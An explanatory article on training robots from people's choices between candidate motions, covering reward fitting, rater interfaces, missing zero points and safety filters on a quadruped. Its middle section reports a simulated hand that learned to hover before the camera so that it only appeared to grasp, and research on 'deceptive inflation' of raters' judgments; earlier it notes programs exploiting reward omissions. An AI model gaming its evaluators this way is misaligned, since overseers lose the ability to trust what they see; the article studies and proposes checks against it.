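# Training robots by having people choose the safer manoeuvre

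## How a person's choice between two motions trains a robot

Engineers can train a robot by showing people several motions it might make, asking which is safer or better, and adjusting its behaviour towards the motions people choose. They have applied the method to robot arms, four-legged robots and driverless cars. It is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning means learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. Chatbot developers use the same name for a standard step in training their chatbots.

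Suppose a person is standing in a delivery robot's way in a corridor. The robot could pass on the left, staying 0.9 metres from the person and reaching the far door in 10 seconds, or on the right, staying only 0.3 metres away but arriving in 7. These two possible motions, called candidates, come from the robot's policy (the program, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into what it does) or from a separate path planner. A person called a rater judges them and picks the left-hand pass. Software stores the pair with the rater's choice. Once it has enough choices, it fits a reward model to them, which is a learned function that scores any motion, tuned to give higher scores to the motions people preferred. A training algorithm then changes the policy so that it makes high-scoring motions more often. The changed policy produces new candidates for people to judge, and the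 process repeats.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran this loop on simulated robots and Atari games, using three simultaneous processes to improve the policy, send pairs of short clips to people and refit the reward model. Repeating the loop matters because the reward model is reliable only for motions similar to those people have judged. As the policy changes, it produces motions nobody has compared, and because training favours high scores, it tends to find motions that the model scores too highly. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting these errors.

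### What a hand-written reward leaves out

Many engineers still write the reward as a formula instead. In *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* (2026), a robot learning to move among pedestrians earns a positive reward only when it reaches its goal without a collision. It loses 0.25 when it fails to keep to the prescribed side of people or strays more than 2.5 metres sideways. *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) uses a smoother formula, with a comfort penalty that grows as a pedestrian comes further inside a set distance and as the robot moves faster. Another term encourages the robot to give way when somebody crosses its path. Engineers can tune the coefficients to trade efficiency against comfort, but somebody has to choose them, and anything the formula leaves out has no effect on the reward. For example, the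 first robot loses the same 0.25 for passing a toddler on the wrong side as for passing an adult who saw the robot approaching.

Such omissions are hard to avoid because ordinary tasks have many unspoken conditions. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of laying a table, where a good reward would cover the arrangement of the cutlery, care with fragile plates, speed, and whether the arm ever points a knife at somebody nearby. *SPLC* (2026), a method for moving through crowds, is motivated by the difficulty of quantifying social norms in hand-written rewards. Programs can also exploit these omissions during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions some that accumulated intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that left a game early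 to escape penalties.

Another alternative is demonstration, in which a person steers the robot through the task and the robot copies. But as Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), people find it hard to demonstrate a motion on an arm with many joints, or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and even to give a manoeuvre a numerical score. They may also not want the robot to behave as they do. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, cites research suggesting that people want a driverless car to drive more timidly than they do. Judging is easier, since someone who could never reverse a lorry into a loading bay can still tell which of two attempts came closer to the wall.

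The method grew out of work in which people gave rewards directly, such as TAMER, a 2009 system that learned from a trainer's numerical feedback. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, independently turned to comparisons in 2011 and trained policies on them directly, without a reward model. Later work fitted reward models to comparisons. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues learned rewards for simulated driving from choices between two trajectories, and in the same year Christiano and colleagues replaced the hand-coded features of earlier reward models with neural networks. The method's present name dates from 2021 and 2022, when developers of language models adopted it.

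### What raters see and how they answer

The simplest judgment is a pairwise comparison, A or B, which carries at most one bit of information, as Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues note in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021). Choosing the best of four motions carries up to two bits. Ranking all four, which can be done in 24 ways, carries up to about 4.6 bits, but the rater must keep all four motions in mind. Larger sets also expose disagreement that a pair can hide. In *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (2026), 54 people each used their own walking habits and social norms to choose one of three or four walking paths that experts had drawn on a camera image. Their answers clustered on more than one path, so there may be no single preferred motion.

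Numerical scores seem to provide even more information. A rater might give a motion 7 out of 10, or call it bad, neutral or good. But the scale is hard to keep steady, because a rater who sees one motion in isolation has nothing to compare it with. Wilde and colleagues compromise with a slider between two motions, which runs from −1 to 1 and records how strongly the rater prefers one. In their user studies with a physical robot, the slider led to better learning than plain choices did.

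A rater may decline to choose because the two motions seem about equal, impossible to compare, or both bad. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that raters couldn't compare. *CHOP* (2026), a method for training navigation policies on choices between paths, lets raters answer "both bad" but excludes those answers from the training data.

How the motions are shown to the rater affects how useful the answer is. If the robot executes both candidates, the rater sees exactly what the hardware does, but the session takes longer and the robot actually performs the bad motion. A simulator can instead show the motions as clips. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and raters typically took three to five seconds to answer. Software can also draw both paths on a single camera image, as in *CHOP*, so that the rater compares them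 in the same scene. The robot need not have driven either path, but the pedestrians in the image cannot react to it. Viewpoint may matter too. *Point of View* (2026) compared how sociable a Toyota service robot seemed from different perspectives as it took two paths through a group of people, each passing the nearest person at 0.95 metres. A reward based only on the smallest clearance would give both paths the same score.

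### From choices to numbers

To fit a reward model, engineers need a rule that links rewards to choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring motion A to motion B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Here R(A) is the total reward of motion A, usually a sum over its time steps. If two motions have equal rewards, a rater is predicted to be equally likely to pick either. If the left-hand pass has a reward of 2 and the right-hand pass a reward of 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the predicted chance that a rater picks the left is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 82 per cent. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings determines the predicted chance that one beats the other.

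Fitting runs the rule backwards. The choices are known and the rewards are not, so the algorithm looks for rewards that make the recorded choices probable. It does this by minimising the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

If the left motion has a reward of 2 and the right motion has a reward of 0.5, a rater who picks the left adds −log 0.82, about 0.20, to the loss, and a rater who picks the right adds −log 0.18, about 1.70. The more surprising choice produces the larger correction. Picking the left pushes the two rewards apart with a strength of 0.18, while picking the right pulls them together with a strength of 0.82. If 82 raters in 100 choose the left, these corrections balance and the rewards stay the same.

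Real raters also make mistakes when the gap between two rewards is large, even though the formula makes such errors very unlikely. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10 per cent chance that the rater answers at random, which lowers the 82 per cent in the example to 79.

A reward with only two ingredients makes it easier to see what the algorithm learns. Let

reward = a × (clearance in metres) − b × (time in seconds)

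with a and b positive and unknown, and suppose for the moment that the rater never errs. She prefers the left-hand pass, 0.9 metres in 10 seconds, to the right-hand one, 0.3 metres in 7 seconds. So 0.9a − 10b exceeds 0.3a − 7b, which reduces to 0.6a > 3b. A metre of clearance is worth more than 5 seconds to her. Next she sees the same left-hand pass beside a wide detour that keeps 1.5 metres away and takes 20 seconds, and she again picks the left-hand pass. That gives 0.6a < 10b, so a metre is worth less than about 17 seconds. Two clicks have put rough bounds on a price that she might have struggled to name.

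Wilde and colleagues describe how, with any number of features, each error-free choice excludes every weighting on one side of a plane, so successive choices shrink the region that remains. A well-chosen next pair of motions divides that region near the middle. Here, a choice between 0.9 metres in 10 seconds and 1.5 metres in 16 seconds would test whether a metre is worth more or less than 10 seconds. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık reports that his group's method of picking the most informative questions was ten times as data-efficient as earlier methods. However, the cruder selection rule that Christiano and colleagues used made performance worse on some tasks.

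When raters can err, probabilities replace the hard bounds. If a = 2 and b = 0.2, a metre is worth 10 seconds, and the left-hand pass, the squeeze on the right and the wide detour have rewards of −0.2, −0.8 and −1.0. The model then predicts that raters will choose the left-hand pass over the squeeze 65 per cent of the time and over the detour 69 per cent of the time. The ratio of the weights represents how much raters value a metre relative to a second. Multiplying both weights by five keeps that ratio the same but raises the percentages to 95 and 98, because larger weights represent raters who choose more consistently.

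A neural network can also learn the wrong preference from the corridor data. In the first pair, the wide pass is on the left. If most pairs are like that, the network can fit the answers by rewarding "left" instead of "wide", and the robot will then squeeze past people whenever the narrow gap is on the left. Kaufmann and colleagues, drawing on work by Tien and colleagues, connect mistakes of this kind to the small amount of information in each comparison. More pairs would help only if the candidates' side and width varied independently.

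A motion can have many outcomes, since the person may step sideways as the robot passes, but a clip shows only one. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) simulated 50 outcomes for each action and scored them on five features, including clearance, progress and collisions. Some of its simulated raters judged an action by its average outcome. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, a behavioural economics model in which people distort small probabilities and give extra weight to losses. The learned reward was better when the fitting rule assumed the same kind of rater that had given the answers. A Bradley-Terry fit may therefore produce a reward that doesn't match what people want if they fear a rare collision more than its odds warrant.

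### The missing zero point

Adding 100 to the reward of every motion, or subtracting 100, changes none of the predicted choices, because the formula contains only differences between rewards. Rewards of 2 and 0.5 give an 82 per cent chance that a person chooses the first motion, and so do rewards of −98 and −99.5. Christiano and colleagues call the position of the rewards "underdetermined" and shift them to an average of zero before training. Comparisons alone can therefore show that people like one motion more than another, but not that they find either one acceptable.

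This is a serious gap for safety. Suppose a corridor is so narrow that the robot would hit the person on either side, giving a glancing knock if it passes on the left and hitting them head-on if it passes on the right. A rater who has to choose picks the glancing knock. The reward model gives it the higher score, and the rater's answer alone looks the same as a choice between two harmless passes. A policy that picks the higher-scoring motion hits the person gently when it should have stopped. Engineers also can't count on raters to treat every collision as unacceptable. In a driving simulation that Bıyık reports, one participant preferred colliding with another car to leaving the road, and a second regarded some collisions as near-misses and thought them acceptable for the sake of speed. A "both bad" answer would supply the missing information, but the Bradley-Terry loss has no term for it.

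The reward's zero point has to come from something other than comparisons, such as absolute labels. In experiments with a powered leg exoskeleton, Bıyık and his collaborators had wearers compare gaits and also rate each one on a scale such as bad, neutral or good. The algorithm then avoided gaits that it predicted would fall in the lowest class. Kaufmann and colleagues report that Cosner and colleagues trained a separate safety model on yes-or-no verdicts about single actions and used comparisons for the main reward. A simpler method would be to include "stop and wait" in every set of candidates and fix its reward at zero. Any motion that raters like less than waiting would then get a negative reward, and the robot could be programmed to wait instead. This would work in a corridor but not on a motorway, where stopping is itself dangerous.

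### From choices to a changed policy

The opening scene uses reinforcement learning on the reward model. The policy tries motions, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This can produce motions better than any that a rater saw, but it can also produce motions that score well only because of errors in the reward model. It also takes a lot of practice. Torne and colleagues think the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs too much data to train robots in the real world, though it works well in simulation. Some robots can skip the practice. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) compute an arm's motion directly from the learned reward by constrained optimisation.

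Imitating the motion people chose is simpler than learning a reward from their choices. One version of *CHOP* fine-tunes (further trains) an existing navigation policy to reproduce the path that raters liked most. Another learns a reward from the same comparisons and uses it to adapt the policy. Imitation gives the policy no learned score to exploit, because the training examples are motions that people picked. But it ignores how bad the rejected motions were, and when every candidate was poor, the policy learns the least poor one.

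Direct optimisation on pairs needs no reward model but still uses the rejected motions. For each pair, the algorithm makes the chosen motion more probable under the policy relative to the rejected one. Kaufmann and colleagues report that researchers hardly used this approach for a long time, until the fine-tuning of language models revived it. Because the training depends only on how probable the two motions are relative to each other, this approach also lacks a zero point.

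The last approach conditions the policy on reward. Torne and colleagues attach the reward model's scores to every recorded motion, good or bad, and train the policy to reproduce each motion when it receives those scores as an extra input. At run time, an operator requests high scores. Even failures are useful, as examples of motions that earn low scores. Choosing which scores to request is awkward because they have no upper limit, and a request far beyond the recorded data may not produce the intended behaviour. Torne and colleagues put the scores on a standard scale to make the choice easier.

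Autonomous reward learning trains a robot on a reward that comes from sensors, success detectors or other models, with no person judging the motions. In ReWiND, which Bıyık describes, a reward model learns to estimate how far a task has progressed from a small set of demonstration videos supplied by people, with some videos played backwards to represent failures. The robot then practises, using that estimate as its reward. *SPLC* belongs in the same category. It fits a reward model to preferences between pairs of motions, but set criteria such as safety and progress towards the goal determine which motion is preferred. Automatic rewards save human time, though Torne and colleagues object that rewards for progress don't account for how the robot carried out the task, which was the reason for asking people in the first place.

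With either kind of reward, safety during training and safety afterwards need separate evidence. Safety after training depends on whether the finished policy keeps the robot at a distance from people when it works among them. Safety during training covers everything the robot does while learning, including the poor candidates it executes for raters to reject and the variations it tries in reinforcement learning. Mehta and Losey avoid trial and error partly because it may be unsafe while a person is physically handling the arm. A policy that learns entirely in simulation endangers nobody while it learns, but it may still misbehave in its first real corridor. A training session on hardware can injure a rater and still produce an excellent policy. The rater's choice cannot prevent harm from a motion the robot has already executed. Protection during the motion has to come from a safety filter,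 which is a controller that alters any command that would break a stated safety condition, or from an operator ready to take control.

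## A simulated robot hand that fooled its raters

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, at the AI labs OpenAI and DeepMind, tried the method on eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards and balancing a pole on a cart. Each task had a hand-written reward formula, built from distances, positions and speeds. The researchers hid the formula from the training algorithm and used it only to score the results.

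Contractors read one or two sentences about each task and then compared clips. After 700 comparisons, or about 35 to 58 minutes of rating, the policies scored nearly as well on the hidden formula as policies trained on it directly. The contractors' answers were usually slightly less useful than answers a program computed from the formula, and at worst the policy needed about twice as many human answers. On a walking robot called Ant, people's answers worked better than the program's, apparently because raters had been told to prefer a robot that was standing upright. The human results come from one training run per task, compared with five for the alternatives, and one author rated the clips for two of the tasks.

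The backflip had no ready-made reward formula. The hopping robot learned to flip repeatedly and land upright from about 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in under an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the blog post that accompanied the paper, the team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the flip, and the result was "a lot less elegant".

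The standard versions of the robot tasks also penalise large torques, or strong twisting forces at the joints. Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because raters can't see torque in a clip. This made the comparison fairer, but the near-match with the hand-written reward therefore covers only qualities that raters can see.

### A grasp that existed only on camera

OpenAI's post describes a failure that doesn't appear in the paper. A robot that should have learned to grasp objects instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. The post doesn't give the number of comparisons or the success rate before or after the change.

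The trick works because a camera records the direction of each point but not its distance. Suppose the object is 1 metre from the camera and the hand is on the same line of sight, 0.8 metres from the camera. In the picture, the hand covers the object much as it would if it were holding the object. The hand also looks 25 per cent larger than it would at the object's distance, but a rater who doesn't know how large it should look could easily miss that.

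The policy needed no notion of a camera or a rater to arrive at this. The reward model had learned from people who saw only the picture, so a hand that merely covered the object scored well and training reinforced it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the general case. They assume that a rater who can't see everything forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the clip with the higher expected reward under that belief. If the same events always produce the same picture, the reward that training recovers, up to a constant, is

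$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Here s is what happened, O(s) is what the rater saw of it, B is the probability the rater assigns to each possible explanation s′, and G is the true reward.

Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and anything else 0, and a rater who sees the hand covering the object is 90 per cent sure that it is a grasp. A real grasp and a hovering hand then both earn 0.9. If the object visibly slips in half of all grasp attempts, attempting a grasp earns 0.45 on average, while hovering earns 0.9 every time. Hovering still earns more if the rater is warned to be suspicious. When the rater is only 10 per cent sure, attempting a grasp earns 0.05 on average and hovering earns 0.1.

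Lang and colleagues show that, even with unlimited comparisons, training favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to the rater. This can lead to what they call "deceptive inflation", where the rater overestimates the policy's behaviour more than they would overestimate the best policy's. It requires no intention to deceive. The other possible result is "overjustification", where the policy sacrifices some real performance to make a good impression. An arm might, for example, take a slow detour to hold each object up to the camera.

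### Clearance, speed and force on video

The same geometry affects judgments of safety, because an arm that brushes a glass and one that passes well behind it can trace the same path across the screen. Speed is also harder to see when a robot moves towards the camera than when it moves sideways. A robot half a metre wide, 4 metres from the camera, shifts by twice its width in the picture when it moves 1 metre sideways, but looks only a third larger when it moves 1 metre closer. A rater who watches from the position of a person in the robot's path therefore has the weaker cue to its speed.

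Force may not be visible at all, since a gripper that squeezes a steel can gently looks the same as one that squeezes it hard. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, found something similar with automatic judges, which did well when success was visible in an object's movement but performed close to chance when it depended on physical contact. That doesn't prove that people would do as badly, though they would see the same pixels.

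No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked people's judgments of robot video against measured distances, speeds or forces. The closest is *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), in which 31 people each judged 25 pairs of simulated drives past a standing person, once in virtual reality, once on video from that person's viewpoint and once on video from above. A participant's choices in any two of these views matched only 67 to 69 per cent of the time. When someone's choice changed between virtual reality and video, the drive they preferred on video tended to be shorter and straighter, and sometimes passed closer to the person. The researchers didn't test these differences statistically.

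They then trained a policy on each set of choices. Over 1,000 simulated drives, the closest approach to the person averaged 1.33 metres for the virtual-reality policy and 1.20 metres for the policy trained on the view from above. A policy trained without any human choices averaged 1.25 metres, so the choices made from above reduced the clearance. People may want more room when they seem to be standing in the robot's way. If so, neither set of choices is a mistake, but the virtual-reality choices are probably closer to what a pedestrian would want. Poor depth perception is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because a view from above shows gaps on the floor clearly.

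### How steadily people answer

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured whether people give the same answer twice. They first asked 12 people to compare motions of a simulated arm moving cans from a table into bins, and then interviewed them. One participant had missed a small collision between a can and the table. Another at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault, but cared less after seeing that the arm could still pick it up. Someone who changes their mind like this will answer inconsistently even if they haven't misread either clip.

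The researchers then built an interface, also called FARPLS, to help raters notice more. Buttons under the two videos jump to moments such as collisions, the pick-up and the release, each shown from the best camera angle. Charts mark any unusual feature of a motion, including features the video can't show, such as contact force. The software presents varied motions first, so raters learn early how motions can differ.

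Forty-two people took part in the test, 21 using FARPLS and 21 using plain side-by-side videos. Each judged 105 different pairs drawn from 30 motions, all of which completed the task. Each person also judged ten of their earlier pairs again, without being told how many repeats there would be. On average, the second answer matched the first 79 per cent of the time with plain videos and 89 per cent with FARPLS, a statistically significant difference. The FARPLS group took longer, at about 31 minutes against 22, but didn't find the work more mentally demanding.

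Some of the gain may have come from the messages FARPLS displayed rather than from the extra information. After every repeated pair, consistent raters saw praise and inconsistent ones saw a reminder to rest and pay attention. The plain version had no such messages. Lyu and colleagues didn't separate the two effects, and they didn't train a reward model on the answers.

The 79 per cent figure also helps in interpreting the virtual-reality study, which never showed participants the same pair twice in the same view. If they were about as inconsistent as the people who used plain videos here, roughly 20 points of the 31 to 33 per cent mismatch between views would have occurred even if the view had stayed the same. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide.

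### Errors that more raters can't remove

Consistent ratings can still be wrong. A rater who mistakes the hovering hand for a grasp every time would score 100 per cent for consistency. Different raters could also agree on the same mistake if they all watch from the same angle.

Suppose each answer independently departs from the rater's settled opinion with the same probability. A 79 per cent match then implies that about 12 per cent of answers are slips, and an 89 per cent match implies about 6 per cent. Slips like these largely cancel out in a majority vote. If each person slips 12 per cent of the time, a majority of three is wrong on 4 per cent of pairs, and a majority of five is wrong on 1.4 per cent.

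When most raters share a blind spot, adding raters makes the wrong answer more likely. Interviews after the test revealed that 14 of the 21 people who had used plain videos had overlooked contact force, and 18 had overlooked power use. Suppose raters compare two motions, and the faster one grips dangerously hard. If the two-thirds who ignore force choose the faster motion and the remaining third all choose the gentler one, a single rater is wrong 67 per cent of the time, a majority of three 74 per cent and a majority of five 79 per cent.

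Software that learns from the raters has the same problem. Zhan, Tao and Cao (2020), in *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning*, trained a network on people's choices to do most of the rating, and suggest that it could also correct labels that people get wrong through fatigue. That is plausible for occasional slips, but if everyone in the training data had accepted the hovering hand, nothing in that data would teach the network to reject it.

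Raters are also poor at judging what they have missed. Both groups in the FARPLS test were asked whether they might have overlooked important details, and their answers averaged close to 4, the neutral midpoint of a seven-point scale. The groups' confidence in their labels didn't differ significantly either, although one group was clearly less consistent.

### Ways to catch a false grasp

A second camera at right angles to the first would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. It wouldn't show everything, because fingers and objects hide each other as they move. *EgoAVFlow* (2026), which describes a method for moving a robot's camera while the robot works, compared fixed viewpoints and found that none kept full visibility throughout the task. Extra angles also take longer to watch. Since people's choices change with the view, every rater should see the same set of angles for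 every pair.

Sensor readings can show raters what no camera angle does, but raters may not act on them. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's total reward displayed above it, as a guide for close calls. In some pairs the higher-scoring motion looked clumsy, and most raters chose the other one. That is reasonable if they are judging which motion looks better. But if the number were grip force, the same habit could teach a robot to move gracefully while crushing what it holds. It is safer to enforce a force limit automatically, rejecting any motion that exceeds it before anyone rates it.

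A "can't tell" button helps only when raters know that they can't see enough. Christiano and colleagues already gave their contractors one, along with an instruction to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", but the hovering hand looked like a successful grasp. Discarding the "can't tell" answers also leaves the reward model with no training data from them about the situations that people find hardest to see. A better approach comes from the instructions for the pole-balancing task, which told contractors to prefer a pole that was visibly still up to one that had gone off the screen. Applied to grasping, that rule would reward the arm for keeping its grip visible, though it would also penalise some good grasps that hide the object.

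Lang and colleagues considered correcting for the blind spot when fitting the reward, by modelling what raters believe about the parts they can't see. This improved results in small experiments, but the method requires engineers to know those beliefs. Even then, the choices in the earlier example reveal only the sum of 0.9 times the value of a real grasp and 0.1 times the value of hovering. No number of comparisons can separate these two values unless another picture distinguishes them.

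Measurement can directly distinguish real grasps from false ones. A simulator already tracks the positions of the hand and object. On a physical robot, the arm can try to lift the object while a camera or scale checks whether it has moved. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) uses the simulator's hidden state in this way to find attempts that a simulated robot had wrongly logged as successes. Researchers could check the clips that raters prefer in the same way. If 5 per cent of those clips contain a false grasp, a random sample of 60 preferred clips has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The sample should include clips from late in training, because a policy may take a long time to learn a trick like the hovering hand.

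## Keeping the robot safe while its motions are compared

Engineers normally have to run a dangerous motion on a physical robot to show it to raters. They can avoid this by using an accurate simulator or drawing paths on recorded camera images. Otherwise, they can run every candidate motion with a safety filter active, or build a simulator from past recordings and let people compare motions there.

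In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) added a safety filter to a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, and used a user's choices to set how cautious the filter should be.

### A limit on how fast clearance may shrink

The filter relies on a control barrier function. This is a quantity, h, that engineers define so that it is zero or more when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't. For a robot approaching a wall, h could be the distance to the wall minus a margin of half a metre. The filter keeps h from going negative by limiting how fast it may fall:

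$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Here α is a positive constant. A robot walking straight at the wall at speed v reduces h at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. If α is 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the margin may walk at up to 2 metres per second. At 0.5 metres its limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at the margin it must stop. If the robot always walks at the limit, h halves about every 0.7 seconds and never reaches zero. Doubling α doubles the speed limit at every distance, so the robot slows down later.

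The filter changes the ordinary controller's command as little as possible to meet this condition. If α is 1 and the robot is 0.8 metres from the margin, a command to walk at 0.6 metres per second passes unchanged, while a command of 1.5 is reduced to 0.8. If the robot can turn, the filter may also steer it aside, because the smallest change that meets the condition may be a change of direction.

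Engineers usually have to leave the filter running after training, since the policy behind it may never have learned to avoid the wall. *CBF-RL* (2025) describes a method that filters the policy's actions during training and also rewards safe behaviour, so that the finished policy can run without the filter. A humanoid robot learned to climb stairs this way.

A filter also affects what raters see. If two policies both head for the wall, the filter slows both of them, and the two motions may look almost the same. The policy then learns little about avoiding walls from the raters' answers. Cosner and colleagues didn't have this problem, because their candidates were different settings of the filter itself.

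### Why cautious margins stop the robot

The speed limit for the wall assumes that the robot knows exactly where the wall is and walks at exactly the commanded speed. Suppose its camera can misplace the wall by 0.1 metres. The true h may then be 0.1 less than the measured one, so the safe limit is v ≤ α(h − 0.1). Legs also slip and lag behind their commands, which requires a further allowance. Cosner and colleagues put all these allowances into one condition, which for a robot walking straight at an obstacle reduces to

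$$(1+b)\,v \le \alpha h - \varphi - a$$

The constant φ allows for differences between the commanded and actual velocity. The constants a and b allow for errors in the obstacle's measured position, and the allowance from b grows with the robot's speed. In the wall example, a would be 0.1α and b would be zero.

The robot now stops where αh equals φ + a. If α is 2, φ is 0.5 and a is 0.2, it stops 0.35 metres short of the original margin. The filter adds this clearance around every obstacle, so it may block a gap that the robot would fit through. Each constant covers the worst case for one kind of error, so their sum covers the unlikely case in which all the errors are at their worst at the same time. When Cosner and colleagues calculated a and b from worst-case bounds in a simulated obstacle course, the robot stayed safe but failed to make progress towards its goal.

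### Letting a user set the margins

How much clearance to give up is a matter of judgment, so the researchers had a user choose the four constants by comparing the resulting walks. They allowed ten values of α, from 0.5 to 5, and eleven values of each of the other three, which makes 13,310 combinations. Their search algorithm, SA-LineCoSpar, tries three combinations in each round.

In the first round, the algorithm picks three settings at random. The robot walks the course with each, and the user says which of two walks was better and whether each walk was safe. The algorithm uses these answers to estimate a utility (a score for how much the user likes a setting) and the uncertainty of that estimate. It assumes that similar settings have similar utilities, so each walk also provides information about neighbouring settings.

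Comparisons affect the estimates through the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley-Terry model. A "safe" label is evidence that the utility is above a threshold, which the researchers set at zero, and an "unsafe" label is evidence that it is below. This provides the zero point that comparisons lack. The paper fits comparisons and labels to a single utility, although the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues describes a separate safety model.

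Estimating every utility at once becomes impractical when there are many settings. In each later round, the algorithm therefore draws a random line through the best setting so far and considers only the settings closest to that line, along with those it has already tried. Of these, it keeps only the settings for which

$$\text{estimated utility} - 0.5 \times \text{standard deviation} > 0$$

A setting with an estimated utility of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4 scores 0.1, so it stays. With a standard deviation of 0.8, it would score −0.1 and drop out. An "unsafe" label also lowers the estimates for similar settings and so steers the search away from the whole region. Settings far from anything the robot has tried start with an expected utility of zero and high uncertainty, so they drop out too. The search therefore tends to spread outwards from settings the user has approved.

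To choose from the remaining settings, the algorithm draws three random utility functions that are plausible given the answers so far, and picks the best setting under each. If the answers leave little doubt, the draws tend to be similar and the robot repeats a setting that worked. Otherwise they differ, and the robot tries a new one. Averaged over 50 runs on artificial utility functions, adding the safety rule reduced the number of unsafe settings tried and barely affected how close the search came to the best setting.

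This rule makes unsafe walks less common but doesn't prevent them. Other algorithms guarantee that the robot never tries an unsafe setting, but they need worst-case estimates, which can exclude safe settings. Cosner and colleagues tolerate some unsafe walks because the filter is still running, so an unsafe setting need not be catastrophic. Their argument requires all four constants to be above zero, but the search range includes zero for φ, a and b. If all three are zero, the filter makes no allowance for error.

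### What changed on the quadruped

The search began with 30 rounds in simulation, where the researchers shifted the measured position of every obstacle by 0.1 metres to imitate a sensing error. The chosen setting took the robot between the obstacles, with what they describe as minor safety violations. They then ran seven more rounds in a laboratory, where the robot located obstacles with its own cameras and a motion-capture system recorded the true positions. The last three rounds were outdoors on grass. The hardware rounds stopped when the user was satisfied.

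| Stage | Walks | α | φ | a | b | Value of h where the robot stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 90 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.37 |
| Laboratory | 21 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Outdoors | 9 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The last column applies the straight-line condition to each chosen setting. At every stage, the user's answers led to a setting that lets the robot come closer to an obstacle before it stops. The outdoor setting lets it come about 27 centimetres closer than the one from simulation. The robot completed the course in the laboratory and outdoors, and the researchers also tried the final setting on other arrangements of obstacles, but they don't report a collision rate for those trials. They refer only to "the user" and don't say how many people gave the answers, so the settings may reflect one person's preferences.

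The constant φ fell outdoors, which is odd because it allows for legs that don't move as commanded, and grass would seem to need a larger allowance than a laboratory floor. Cosner and colleagues don't explain the change, though the user had judged only nine walks outdoors.

Only the relaxed guarantee covers sensing error, and it requires a and b to be at least as large as their worst-case values. For the cautious setting in simulation, the paper lists those values as a = 0.0651 and b = 0.485. But its formula requires an a of at least 0.2 for a position error of 0.1 metres with α at 2, so the two numbers may be swapped. In either order, the worst-case b is above 0.05, the largest value in the search range, so the engineers had given up this guarantee before the user judged any walks.

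A weaker guarantee remains. If the robot measures obstacles exactly, φ is above zero and the filter can always find an allowed command, then

$$h \ge -\frac{\delta^2}{4\varphi\alpha}$$

where δ is the largest error in the robot's velocity. For an error of 0.2 metres per second, the laboratory setting allows h to fall to about −0.004 and the outdoor setting to −0.02. That is a small intrusion into the margin, but real cameras don't measure obstacles exactly. A later paper from the same group, Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, presents the quadruped work as a demonstration of tuning "while still preserving safety guarantees". That overstates the result, because the original paper explicitly relaxes the robust safety requirements.

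### When the robot can't carry out the safe command

Even the weaker guarantee holds only if the robot can do what the filter requires. Cosner and colleagues capped the A1's speed at 0.3 metres per second forwards and 0.2 backwards, but with the setting chosen in simulation, a robot at h = 0 would have to retreat at about 1.1 metres per second. When the filter had no solution, the researchers counted the setting as unsafe and limited the command to the permitted range. That is reasonable for a slow robot among fixed obstacles, but a faster one may need more braking force than it can produce.

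Janwani, Daş and colleagues criticise the quadruped study for this reason in *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023). Their method starts with several backup manoeuvres that stay within the robot's limits, such as stopping or turning at the maximum rate. The filter allows a driver's command only if a backup manoeuvre could still bring the robot to a safe state within a fixed time. A neural network chooses the manoeuvre, having learned from example drives in which the driver labelled the right one. The network reached 97 per cent accuracy during training, and the researchers tested the system on a tracked robot.

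The driver's preference therefore affects which safe escape the robot prepares, but not how well the robot is protected. If the network chooses badly, the driver may get a left turn when they wanted to stop, but the robot should still avoid the obstacle. This holds only if the backup manoeuvres designed by engineers work, and the vehicle model and the robot's estimate of the obstacle's position are accurate.

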